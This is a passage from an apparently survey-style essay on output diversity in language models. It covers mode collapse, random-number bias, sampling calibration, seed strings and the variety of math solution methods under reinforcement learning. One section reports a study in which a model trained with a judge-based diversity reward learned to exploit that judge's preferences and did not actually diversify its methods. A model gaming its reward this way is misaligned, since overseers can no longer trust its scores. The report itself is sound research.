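With 1,000 answers, every method finds nearly everything, so the difference between 92.21% and 94.10% isn't very informative. In the other columns, which are more useful, adding probabilities to the user's message lowered coverage noticeably, while adding them to the system prompt made almost no difference. The form of the request had a larger effect than the probabilities.

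Results were more mixed for a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters. With the system prompt, asking for probabilities raised its coverage of the fixed answers from 72% to 79% at 50 answers. With the user's message, asking for probabilities lowered its open-ended coverage from 26% to 24% at 200 answers.

Liu and colleagues' test wasn't a direct replication, because it asked for all the answers, while Zhang and colleagues asked for five or 20 at a time. A model asked for only five can give the same obvious answers in each new list, so telling it to sample at random can help more than it would with a model asked for every answer, which has to go beyond the obvious ones anyway. Liu and colleagues also tested an older model and a small one, and Zhang and colleagues had found larger gains in more capable models.

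I would expect most of the benefit to come from the list, with probabilities adding something for short lists of longer texts.

 

A cleaner test would run the same prompt with and without the request for probabilities, keep the number of answers per reply the same, and have people group the answers by idea.

### Product ideas and research ideas

Researchers who study brainstorming were asking for lists of ideas before verbalized sampling existed. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) compared ways of getting product ideas from GPT-4. The most effective was a version of the draft-and-revise procedure that Deng and colleagues later combined with personas. Its ideas were nearly as varied as those from groups of people, as measured by embedding similarity.

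In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short research ideas on each topic. The prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. Only about 200 ideas per topic (5%) remained after they removed near-duplicates, which they defined as ideas whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. That threshold can also remove different ideas on the same subject, but the share of non-duplicates kept falling as the list grew, which suggests that the model was running out of new ideas under that prompt.

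In their study of personas, Deng and colleagues sorted ideas for fitness products by fitness goal, psychological need and product form. Nine goals, nine needs and ten forms make 810 possible combinations. Ninety-nine people with ten ideas each covered 208 of these combinations, while 99 conversations with GPT-4o covered 89.

People's first ideas already varied more than the models' did. In random groups of ten people, the first ideas covered an average of 14.3 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 4.2 for the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten identical ideas would score 3. After the first idea, people and GPT-4o both added about one new category per idea, and GPT-4o's lists were about as broad as a person's, but they kept starting with similar ideas.

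Ordinary personas change the starting point, while drafting and revising broadens the list. These are the numbers of combinations covered, compared with 208 for people:

| Method | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Draft and revise | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Both | 264 | 274 | 263 |

A language model sorted the answers into categories. A second model gave the same label 77% of the time and produced nearly the same ranking of methods. The categories are broad, so two quite different running watches could count as the same idea. But rewording an idea shouldn't change its category, so these gains are better evidence of new content than a change in embedding distance would be.

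It is less clear which part of the draft-and-revise procedure helps. The model wrote all ten ideas in one reply when it used the procedure, but only one idea per turn when it didn't. When Deng and colleagues applied the procedure to one idea at a time, it still helped, but it added less to the effect of the personas. Some of the gain may come from writing the whole list at once. People who followed a similar procedure did not produce more varied ideas.

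Making each list broader can also make the first ideas more alike across conversations. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, drafting and revising more than doubled the number of combinations, but the first ideas in groups of ten conversations covered 7.1 categories, down from 9.1. People who each took the first idea would therefore end up with more similar products, even though someone who read all ten ideas would see more variety.

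## Can chat models pick at random when told to?

Every count of ideas so far has needed a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Asking for a random whole number from 0 to 10 avoids that problem, because anyone can see whether two numbers match. The right distribution is also known, since each of the 11 numbers should appear about 9% of the time over many separate conversations.

### The number seven

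West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, repeated this request until they had 1,500 usable replies from each model. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, with four chat models made from it, at sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three were Tülu 3 models taken after training on example answers, after training on preferences, and at the end of post-training.

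The chat models all chose 7 too often, and Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. The base models chose much more evenly, though 7 was their most common number too. People also favour 7 when asked for a random number. The larger models chose less evenly than the smaller ones in every case, including among the base models.

West and Potts then asked for ten random numbers in one reply. The totals became more even, since a model writing a list can avoid numbers it has already used. But the chat models' lists most often contained no repeats, which happens in only about one in 650 truly random lists. Random lists most often contain three repeats, and so did the base models' lists.

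They also had the models play two games against a program that could read the models' probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, the program played whatever would beat the model's most likely move. In hide and seek, it searched the model's most likely hiding place. The score was the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. A perfectly random player would score 0 in the first game and 71.4 in the second.

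| | Base | Tülu 3, example answers only | Tülu 3, finished | Llama-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of number lists, 8B | 13.9 | 52.3 | 129.1 | 115.1 |
| Unevenness of number lists, 70B | 29.2 | 21.8 | 18.3 | 43.6 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | −21.6 | −25.4 | −40.1 | −36.9 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | −15.0 | −21.3 | −33.6 | −50.1 |
| Hide and seek, 8B | 33.8 | −18.2 | −55.2 | −13.0 |
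| Hide and seek, 70B | 51.0 | 6.2 | −33.6 | −38.0 |

The base models scored best in both games at both sizes, though they still lost more rounds of rock-paper-scissors than they won. The chat models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The games are a less direct test than the numbers, because a model has access to the earlier rounds and might be using them to predict its opponent's next move.

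The last task was to write a four-line poem on an everyday topic. Paid raters compared pairs of poems by the 70B base model and two of the chat models. On all four topics, they ranked a poem by the base model as most original, but they never ranked one of its poems as most pleasant. The raters judged the originality of single poems rather than variety, and four topics is very few. But the printed examples do show repetition, since one chat model's five poems about coffee have only two different opening lines and all mention lifting fog.

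### Is the comparison with base models fair?

A base model continues text and may not recognize a command as something to follow. West and Potts therefore gave it the request without the chat models' conversation format, and they note that the wording may have differed slightly. Llama-Instruct also received a standing message describing it as an expert at following instructions. These differences, rather than post-training, could explain some of the gap.

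A base model doesn't have one fixed way of choosing a random number, either. For *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026), researchers tried 100 different opening texts on base models, looking for the one that produced random choices most like those of the trained models. They report that training on example answers moves a model sharply towards the best match, and that later training sharpens the distribution further. A different opening text might therefore have made West and Potts' base model look more like the chat models. (For random colours and one-word metaphors about time, none of the 100 texts gave a good match.)

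Comparing the Tülu 3 models with each other avoids this problem, since they all received the same conversation format. In both games and at both sizes, the finished model did worse than the one trained only on example answers. On the number lists, its answers were spread much less evenly at 8B but slightly more evenly at 70B. *Sample What You Say* (2026) also cites work in which the collapse onto one answer grew at every stage of post-training. So the prompt can't explain the whole effect, though it could explain part of the gap between the base model and the first chat model.

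Temperature doesn't explain the difference either. West and Potts raised the temperature of the 8B chat models until their next-token distributions had at least as much entropy as the base model's, but the chat models' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's. Much of the extra randomness went into replies that weren't valid numbers.

However, an even spread might reflect the base model's uncertainty about what kind of text it is continuing, rather than good control over its randomness. A request for unequal odds, such as heads 70% of the time, would test control better, but West and Potts didn't include one.

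### Describing a die and rolling one

A chat model can correctly state the odds of a fair die, one in six for each face, every time it is asked. But to roll the die fairly, it has to assign the six faces equal probabilities when the software draws the token. A single reply can't show whether it did, because any face is a valid roll. If every user got a 4, none of them could tell from their own reply that anything was wrong.

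Training that grades replies one at a time also misses how those replies are distributed. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* that neither the usual training of base models nor post-training rewards a model for matching an intended distribution.

Stating the odds in the prompt can make the choice less random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a case where two options should come up 70% and 30% of the time, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. The model's top option was about 665 times as probable as the other when the prompt left out the odds, and about 2.5 million times as probable when it included them. Correcting the latter ratio to 2.3 to 1 would take a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

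GPT-4o did something similar when *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) asked it 1,000 times to flip a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. Its score is exactly what it would get by answering "tails" every time. Tails is the best guess for each flip, so GPT-4o may have been predicting each flip instead of simulating the coin.

Telling a chat model not to give its most common answer doesn't make its choices random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that the model tested always complied but then favoured another answer.

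Newer models have these difficulties too. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) covers eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and reports that language models struggle to draw numbers from standard statistical distributions.

### Valid answers and evenly spread answers

A model can fail at a random choice in two ways: by giving answers that aren't allowed or by repeating a few that are. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, measure these separately. If $V$ is the set of valid answers and $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, then

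$$\text{validity}=\sum_{y\in V}p(y),\qquad \text{diversity}=\frac{e^{H}}{|V|}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the valid answers alone, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. Diversity is therefore the effective number of answers divided by the number available. Suppose a model asked for a random US state says Texas 50% of the time, California 40%, and nonsense 10%. Its validity is 0.9, but its diversity is only 0.04, because it gives the equivalent of two states out of 50.

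Banayeeanzade and colleagues define two kinds of calibration that differ from the usual one, in which a model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. A model has good *order calibration* if every token that can lead to a valid answer is more probable than every token that can't. It has good *shape calibration* if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers it leads to. For example, when a model is asked to name a US state, "New" should have a probability of 8%, because four of the 50 states begin with it.

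Researchers tested this on US states and short strings of random digits, where they could list every valid answer and calculate its exact probability. Raising the temperature made the probabilities of valid answers more even, but it also made invalid answers more likely. Filters such as min-p, which discard improbable tokens, helped only if the cutoff was in the right place.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues then tried a filter that was given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens they were. For US states, the 8B version of Llama-Instruct reached 1 on both measures with this filter and a suitable temperature. The filter keeps only the most probable tokens, so the valid ones must have ranked highest, and the model's error was in how it divided the probability among them. When the digits in a string also had to meet a condition on their sum, even this filter fell short, so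 some invalid tokens must have outranked valid ones.

A simple example shows why it's hard to have both validity and diversity. Suppose the ten digits are the ten most probable tokens, and each token is a fixed fraction as probable as the one above it. To keep 99% of the probability on digits, that fraction can be at most 0.63. The most common digit then appears at least 37% of the time, and the effective number of digits is at most 5.6 out of 10. The loss compounds with each added digit, so for three-digit strings, the effective number is at most about 18% of the 1,000 possible strings. Real probabilities are less regular, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues present their general version of this result as an explanation of how the trade-off can arise, not as a literal description of a language model.

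They also asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world. The vast majority of its answers were "Valparaíso, Chile", though they don't report a percentage.

### Random names, and training on random numbers

Baldelli and colleagues wrote 102 requests for random names, cities, animals, foods and similar things, and collected 100 answers to each from 12 open models. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, gave about six different answers per 100, and Qwen3 14B, from Alibaba, gave about 11. In both families, the smallest model had the highest count. The count includes invalid answers, so a small model's mistakes may make it look more varied.

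A preference for 7 shows poor control of randomness. The model knows the other ten numbers, and we can't infer from its choice how many plots it could write. But the same lack of control could be partly why it repeats plots, and Baldelli and colleagues' main experiment gives some evidence for this.

They trained the models further on requests for random numbers from 24 kinds of mathematical distribution. The training examples contained no cities or stories. They then repeated the 102 requests and ran *NOVELTYBENCH*, which has a combined score for variety and quality. The table shows results for four of the 12 models before and after training on the exact target probabilities.

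| Model | Different answers per 100, before | After | *NOVELTYBENCH* score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.8 | 40.1 | 2.27 | 2.86 |
| Qwen3 14B | 10.9 | 49.1 | 3.39 | 4.10 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 36.2 | 73.0 | 3.79 | 2.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5 | 17.7 | 2.56 | 2.39 |

After number training, eight of the 12 models gave significantly more varied answers. The training can't have taught Gemma any new cities, so the extra valid ones it gave must have been in the model already. But GPT-OSS's answers became less useful as they became more varied, and many of the models got worse at arithmetic.

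### Too much variety

A target can call for less randomness as well as more, as *Sample What You Say* notes. If a coin should land heads 70% of the time, a model that splits its answers evenly is too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure this with the probability that two independent answers match:

$$C=\sum_i p_i^2,\qquad R=\frac{C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{target}}}$$

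For the 70% coin, $C$ is 0.58. A model that always outputs heads has an $R$ of 1.72, which indicates mode collapse, and an even split has an $R$ of 0.86, which indicates over-dispersion. A model that outputs tails 70% of the time gets the ideal score of 1, because $R$ compares only the amount of variety.

Skobelev and colleagues had four small chat models answer survey questions as members of particular demographic groups. Before training, three of the models repeated themselves too much, with a median $R$ between 1.6 and 2.9, while Qwen3.5-2B was closest to 1. Training on a few real answers raised Qwen3.5-2B's $R$ to 2.22 on one survey, but training on more than about 3,000 examples brought all four models within 10% of the human level.

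On programming problems, both Qwen models began with more varied code than people wrote, and the lowest median $R$ was 0.74. However, the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be readable as Python. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from mistakes.

### Borrowing randomness from a string

Misaki and Akiba improved models' random choices without training. Their prompt tells the model to write a random string and then use it to choose. For example, the characters in "k7Q" have the standard codes 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 3. If 0 means rock, 1 and 2 mean paper, and 3 to 9 mean scissors, the model plays scissors. This mapping gives rock, paper and scissors odds of 10%, 20% and 70%.

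The table shows how far 100 choices were from the target odds on average (Jensen–Shannon divergence, multiplied by 1,000). Even a proper random number generator doesn't score 0, because 100 draws rarely match them exactly.

| Task | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, string | DeepSeek-R1, plain | DeepSeek-R1, string | Random number generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 15.6 | 4.4 | 36.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
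| Coin with 30% heads | 117.3 | 9.6 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, equal odds | 60.6 | 7.1 | 106.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 10/20/70 | 113.1 | 9.8 | 49.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Nine options, one at 36% | 290.3 | 34.2 | 138.2 | 18.1 | 13.7 |

The string works even if its characters aren't very random, because adding them up cancels much of the bias. Suppose each character's code has a 70% chance of being odd, independently of the others. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) specifies 16 characters in one version of its prompt. With that many, the chance that the total is odd differs from 50% by less than one in a million. A model that uses only the first character loses this benefit.

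The randomness still comes from the software's draws and accumulates over the string's many tokens. Misaki and Akiba also report that long reasoning produces complex strings at a temperature of 0, but a complex string isn't necessarily random. If the model writes the same string in every conversation, it will make the same choice every time.

The software can also supply the string. A prompt in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes a string generated in advance and an instruction not to write a new one. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found that powerful models are bad at sampling directly but can convert a supplied seed into choices with the right odds. The model then does the arithmetic, and all the randomness needed for the choice can come from outside it.

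The string method doesn't help every model. Misaki and Akiba say that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get the arithmetic wrong, and Baldelli and colleagues found that the method is brittle and takes more compute than asking directly.

On *NOVELTYBENCH*, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.7 different answers out of eight when the prompt simply asked for diversity, and 6.2 when it used the string. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 gave an average of 5.6, a gain more than half as large. For most requests, the model listed some options and used the string to pick one. For creative requests, it more often wrote a template and used the string to fill in several parts.

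In both cases, the model has to supply the options. If it lists the same five jokes in every conversation, choosing among them perfectly at random will never produce a sixth. A template can at least combine familiar parts in new ways.

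## Do differently written solutions use different strategies?

A maths problem usually has one correct answer but often several ways to reach it. If a researcher keeps only the correct solutions, those solutions can differ only in their method and in how they are written. This makes mathematics useful for distinguishing new ideas from new wording.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, illustrate the distinction with the equation $x^2-5x+6=0$. These three solutions are adapted from theirs:

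- **Quadratic formula:** $x=\frac{5\pm 1}{2}$, so $x=2$ or $x=3$.
- **Quadratic formula in other notation:** Let $D=25-24$. The roots are $r_1=\frac{5-\sqrt{D}}{2}$ and $r_2=\frac{5+\sqrt{D}}{2}$, which are 2 and 3.
- **Factoring:** $(x-2)(x-3)=0$, so $x=2$ or $x=3$.

One measure designed for mathematics is the share of distinct equations in a set of solutions. The two solutions by the quadratic formula contain six equations, all distinct, so they score 1. The first solution and the factoring solution also contain six, but "x = 2" and "x = 3" appear in both, so they score 0.67. Changing the letters therefore scores higher than changing the method.

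Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, call variation in method "approach-level diversity". By their definition, two correct solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- how they set up the problem, such as substituting directly or defining an auxiliary function
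- the viewpoint, such as coordinates or classical geometry

The definition doesn't specify how much two solutions must differ to count as different strategies. Hu and colleagues count factoring as a different solution path. But Lee and colleagues selected problems using a prompt under which any problem that reduces to one standard equation, such as a quadratic, has a single approach.

### Do people agree on what counts as a new method?

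Lee and colleagues collected 80 pairs of correct, model-written solutions to 20 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. They balanced the pairs so that half shared an approach, by their own labels. Two of 17 annotators then judged each pair without seeing those labels. All 17 had at least a bachelor's degree in a field related to engineering.

The two annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. Agreement was 91% for algebra but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability, so even trained people often disagree about whether a method is new. Lee and colleagues settled the disagreements themselves.

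An AI judge, GPT-5.2, matched the final labels on 85% of the pairs. It differed from the annotators on only two of the 64 pairs on which they had agreed, so it must have matched the final label on just six of the 16 disputed pairs. The judge is reliable when the answer is clear to people, but its decisions on borderline cases are weak evidence.

### Rewording and shared setup

Lee and colleagues had solutions rewritten without changing the method, to test whether the usual measures depend on the method or the wording. The lighter rewrites made only local changes, such as replacing $y=mx+b$ with $mx-y+b=0$. The heavier ones also changed the presentation, for example from compact to wordy.

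The lighter rewrites made pairs of solutions with the same method less similar than the original pairs with different methods, whether similarity was measured by shared two-word sequences or by embeddings. Changing the presentation as well added little. But the comparison makes this result more likely, because the rewrites were deliberately reworded, while both solutions in each original pair came from the same model and shared its habits of phrasing. The test shows that rewording can distort these measures, but not how often it does so in ordinary output.

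The opposite error comes from text that most correct solutions share, such as the restated problem, the standard setup and the format of the answer. For each problem, Lee and colleagues calculated how common each word of a solution was among the correct solutions, then took the average. The median across problems was 61%. On problems above the median, both measures were much worse at telling the same approach from a different one, because the text describing the method had less influence on the score.

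A larger test used ordinary solutions from three base models. Lee and colleagues built pairs of four-solution sets in which one set contained one more approach than the other, and checked whether five measures scored the more varied set higher. The measures did well at distinguishing one approach from two, but much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four. So they can often detect that a model uses only one approach, but are less useful for showing that a new prompt or training method has added a third.

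One of the five measures uses a language model to break each solution into reasoning steps before comparing solutions. When Lee and colleagues compared pairs of solutions instead of sets, this measure did no better than counting shared two-word sequences. Embedding distance did worst, which is consistent with its poor performance on open-ended writing.

### What training on correct answers does to methods

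In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, software or another model checks the final answers, and training makes the correct attempts more probable. A common version, called GRPO, scores each attempt relative to the others in its group:

$$z_k=\frac{r_k-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_k$ is 1 if attempt $k$ is correct and 0 if it isn't, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

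Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a quadratic equation. It uses the formula correctly four times, factors correctly once, and gets three answers wrong. Each correct attempt scores 0.77, whichever method it uses, and each wrong one scores −1.29. The formula is still reinforced four times as much as factoring in total, because the model used it correctly four times as often. If the model never factors in a group of attempts, factoring isn't reinforced at all. The more common method can therefore crowd out the other.

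Lee and colleagues trained the base models Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and with three variants that also reward variety. DQO rewards attempts whose embeddings are spread out, DIVER-TD rewards different text, and DIVER-ED rewards equations that don't appear in the other attempts.

They then estimated how many approaches would appear among 16 correct solutions. They sampled 64 solutions per problem, kept the correct ones, and had GPT-5.2 sort them by approach. If $M$ solutions are correct and $n_i$ of them use approach $i$, the expected count is

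$$\text{Cov@16}=\sum_i\left(1-\frac{\binom{M-n_i}{16}}{\binom{M}{16}}\right)$$

Each term is the probability that approach $i$ appears at least once when 16 of the $M$ solutions are drawn at random. If all 64 solutions are correct, an approach used four times adds 0.69 to the count, and an approach used once adds 0.25.

| Training | 3B, main run | 3B, average of three runs | 3B, main run, Claude as judge | 7B |
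|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.302 | – | 2.129 | 1.956 |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.707 | 1.791 | 1.761 |
| DQO | 1.853 | 1.690 | 1.766 | 1.508 |
| DIVER-TD | 1.519 | 1.613 | 1.756 | 1.524 |
| DIVER-ED | 1.884 | 1.753 | 1.712 | 1.573 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than its base model. In the main 3B run, DQO and DIVER-ED beat ordinary GRPO, but that advantage isn't reliable. Over three runs, the differences between methods were small compared with the variation between runs. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, GRPO beat all three variants, as it did at 7B.

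The gap between base and trained models is more certain, though it depends on comparing equal numbers of *correct* solutions. Training raised the 3B model's accuracy on a harder set of problems from 15% to 28%, so the base model generally needs more attempts to produce 16 correct solutions. If each model had only 16 attempts, the difference might be smaller. The check also covers only the final answer, so a faulty argument that reaches the right number could count as an extra approach.

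The problems aren't typical either, because Lee and colleagues kept only those for which GPT-5.2 could propose at least three distinct approaches that a small model could carry out. About a third of the MATH problems passed, compared with 0.7% of those in GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. The counts come from 150 problems on which every 3B model also produced at least 16 correct solutions. Problems with only one sensible method would have little variety to lose. Approaches missing from 16 solutions might also still appear in a larger sample.

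### More wordings of fewer methods

Between steps 25 and 100 of the 100 training steps, DIVER-TD's text diversity rose. To find out why, Lee and colleagues split the average distance between solutions into two parts:

$$TD=\alpha\,\mu_{\text{same}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mu_{\text{different}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of pairs that use the same approach, and the two $\mu$'s are the average distances within and between approaches. The total can rise because same-approach pairs move apart, because different-approach pairs do, or because more pairs use different approaches. Same-approach pairs moving apart accounted for 80.6% of the increase.

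The equation reward similarly taught the models to write the same methods in more ways. Sets of solutions that used one approach came to contain more distinct equations, while sets that mixed two approaches hardly changed.

These results show that a diversity score can rise while the number of methods falls. They concern training, though, so a prompt might not have the same effect.

### Does using several methods help?

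Lee and colleagues also tested whether different approaches are useful. They gave a model written plans for solving each problem, collected solutions that followed each plan, and compared sets of equal size that drew on one, two or four plans. Single solutions were equally good on average in each kind of set, so any difference came from the mixture. These are the results for 16 solutions per problem:

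| Model | Majority answer correct, one plan | Four plans | At least one correct, one plan | Four plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 64.9% | 81.7% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% | 57.4% | 69.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.2% | 71.6% | 83.9% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, its own plans | 67.4% | 69.8% | 84.6% | 86.7% |

A likely reason is that solutions with the same approach tend to fail together, so a second approach gives the model another chance to solve the problem. The gains were smaller when GPT-4o mini wrote its own plans. In the other rows, GPT-5.2 wrote the plans, and Lee and colleagues had already removed those that didn't work.

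Another experiment compared two small models trained on replies that each contained three solutions. For one model, the solutions used three different approaches, and for the other, they used the same approach in three formats. The model trained on different approaches was 11.7 percentage points more accurate on problems whose alternative approaches it could carry out. On 30 problems whose alternatives were too hard for it, its advantage was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

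### Rewarding variety through a judge

Rewards for different text or equations didn't capture differences in method, so Lee and colleagues tried rewarding different methods directly. During training, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters sorted the correct attempts by method. In one version, each attempt earned a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the number of attempts that used the same method. Two other versions used different formulas.

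GPT-5.2, which was not used in this training, then counted between 1.43 and 1.50 approaches in 16 correct solutions, fewer than after ordinary GRPO (1.79). The Qwen judge counted more, between 1.66 and 1.79, although before training it had counted fewer than GPT-5.2 (2.03 compared with 2.30). Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to exploit the Qwen judge's preferences instead of broadening its methods. Even by Qwen's count, the reward wasn't very effective, since the figure after ordinary GRPO was 1.70.

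Hu and colleagues had more success with a similar idea. They divide each attempt's score by $f^{\alpha}$, where $f$ is the number of attempts that share its strategy and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\alpha=1$, the four correct uses of the quadratic formula in the earlier example would together receive the same score as the single use of factoring.

They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME, a US mathematics competition. They measured the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts was correct, and averaged it over values of $k$ from 1 to 64. The average was 0.131 before reinforcement learning, 0.116 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 0.160 after reinforcement learning with the adjustment. They also report that their model covered more of the strategies that people had identified.

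A model can't raise its chance of a correct answer by fooling the judge, so the gain in accuracy is convincing. It is weaker evidence that the model used more methods, since accuracy can improve for other reasons. The studies also differ in ways that could explain the contrast. Hu and colleagues started from models already trained to follow instructions, used a larger judge here (72 billion parameters, against 35 billion for Lee and colleagues), and applied the adjustment differently. Having an independent judge count the approaches in Hu and colleagues' solutions would help settle the question.

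### Asking for another method

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 80 competition problems to test what happens when a user simply asks for a different method, which none of these training comparisons shows. As a reference, they grouped solutions that people had posted on the Art of Problem Solving website into 217 strategies. Then they asked four chat models to solve each problem with "MULTIPLE DISTINCT strategies". They explained in the prompt that changes in algebra, order or detail don't make a strategy distinct.

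| Model | Valid strategies | Human strategies found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 46% |

Together, the models found 81% of the human strategies and 50 valid ones that weren't in the reference set. Two AI coders matched each solution to a strategy, and people settled the coders' disagreements. People also checked a sample of the labels on which the coders agreed, and chose the same strategy 85% of the time.

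The comparison with people is harsh on the models because it sets one reply against the combined work of a whole community. The prompt also didn't say how many strategies to give. Yang and colleagues ran the prompt twice more on 20 of the problems. GPT-5.4's total rose from 28 to 35 of the 55 human strategies, and the best model, Gemini, reached 39. So one reply understates how many strategies a model can produce, though the later runs added fewer new ones.

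These results show that the models can list several methods when asked, but not how much asking helps. Yang and colleagues compared the request with a single plain solution per problem, and would have needed many to see which strategies appeared without it. Claude also solved fewer of the 80 problems when asked for several solutions (69) than when asked for one (76).

In an earlier test, Ye, Gu and colleagues showed ten models one or more human solutions to a math problem and asked for a new one (*Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*, 2024). Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a solution that was both correct and new in 67% of cases, compared with 30% for GPT-4o.

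Those figures are probably too high. The prompt contained complete solutions, including the answer, and AI judges counted a new attempt as correct if they decided it led to the same result. A solution could count as new if its intermediate steps varied significantly or if it was much simpler or more complex, so a rewritten version of the same method might have passed. Ye and colleagues also report that about 95% of the new solutions differed from every human solution in their collection. But this second check added nothing in 400 of the 605 cases, because the prompt already contained all of those human solutions.

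### Forbidding the method just used

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, went further and banned techniques that a model had used. In their method, "denial prompting", GPT-4 solves a programming problem and lists the techniques in its solution, such as a for loop or recursion. The next prompt forbids one of them, and the process repeats up to five times. Lu and colleagues applied it to 199 problems from the easiest level of Codeforces, a programming contest site, then tested several models on the results. These are the figures for GPT-4:

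| Number of bans | Correct programs | Programs that obeyed the bans | Techniques not found in 30 human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% | 100% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 75.4% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 33.0% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 14.4% | 15.3% |

The bans made GPT-4 use more unusual techniques, but under four or more bans, none of its programs was both correct and within the rules. Newer models are much better at programming, so their accuracy may fall less steeply. A more lasting problem is that some of the new techniques may change how a program is written but not its strategy. For example, a programmer can often replace a for loop with a while loop without changing the algorithm.

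In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) compared whole algorithms instead, using 1,000 contest problems and 24 models. They asked each model for 50 solutions in separate attempts and measured variety with the Vendi score, which applies the exponential-of-entropy formula to the similarities between programs. The most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, compared with 14.27 for the human programs. They then tried to increase variety in three open models by changing the temperature, using verbalized sampling, or repeatedly asking for a solution different from the earlier ones. The best result was 70.5% of the human score for the same number of solutions.

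The score comes from an embedding model that Jangra and Muresan trained on AI judgments of whether two programs use different algorithms. The training raised the model's AUC against a panel of six language models only from 0.686 to 0.727. A human score of 14 from about 25 programs per problem also seems too high to be a count of algorithms, since few contest problems have 14 algorithmically different solutions. Some of the gap between humans and the model probably reflects style, because the 25 programmers have different coding habits, while the model may write all its programs in the same style.

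Still, one model with a suitable prompt produced more variety than the plain solutions of all 24 models combined. More specific prompts may work better than a general request for something different. Jangra and Muresan cite work by Narula and colleagues on 11 programming tasks, in which irrelevant details such as a project's codename changed which algorithms a model chose. Naming the algorithm in the prompt countered this most reliably, but then the idea comes from the user.

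## Is the missing variety lost or suppressed?

A chat model that uses an algorithm only when the user names it can still write the program, but it may have lost the ability to come up with the algorithm itself. Or it may still come up with the algorithm, but so rarely that nobody has seen it happen. A single unprompted use would show that the model still has the ability, so the simplest test is to collect more answers.

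If an idea has probability $p$ in each independent sample, it appears at least once in $n$ samples with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it,

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

An idea that has a 0.001 probability of appearing in any one answer needs about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model for each prompt, and a sample of that size would include the idea only about 5% of the time.

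A model can also have many rare ideas. Suppose it has 100 of them, each with a probability of 0.001, so that together they make up a tenth of its answers. Fifty samples would typically include about five of the 100 and give no evidence of the other 95.

### A million poems

The largest search for rare outputs is Matthews and Hamilton's *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), which collected 1.13 million poems from 16 open chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 19 models each write a prompt for every combination. Each of the 16 chat models then wrote one poem for each of the resulting 70,680 prompts.

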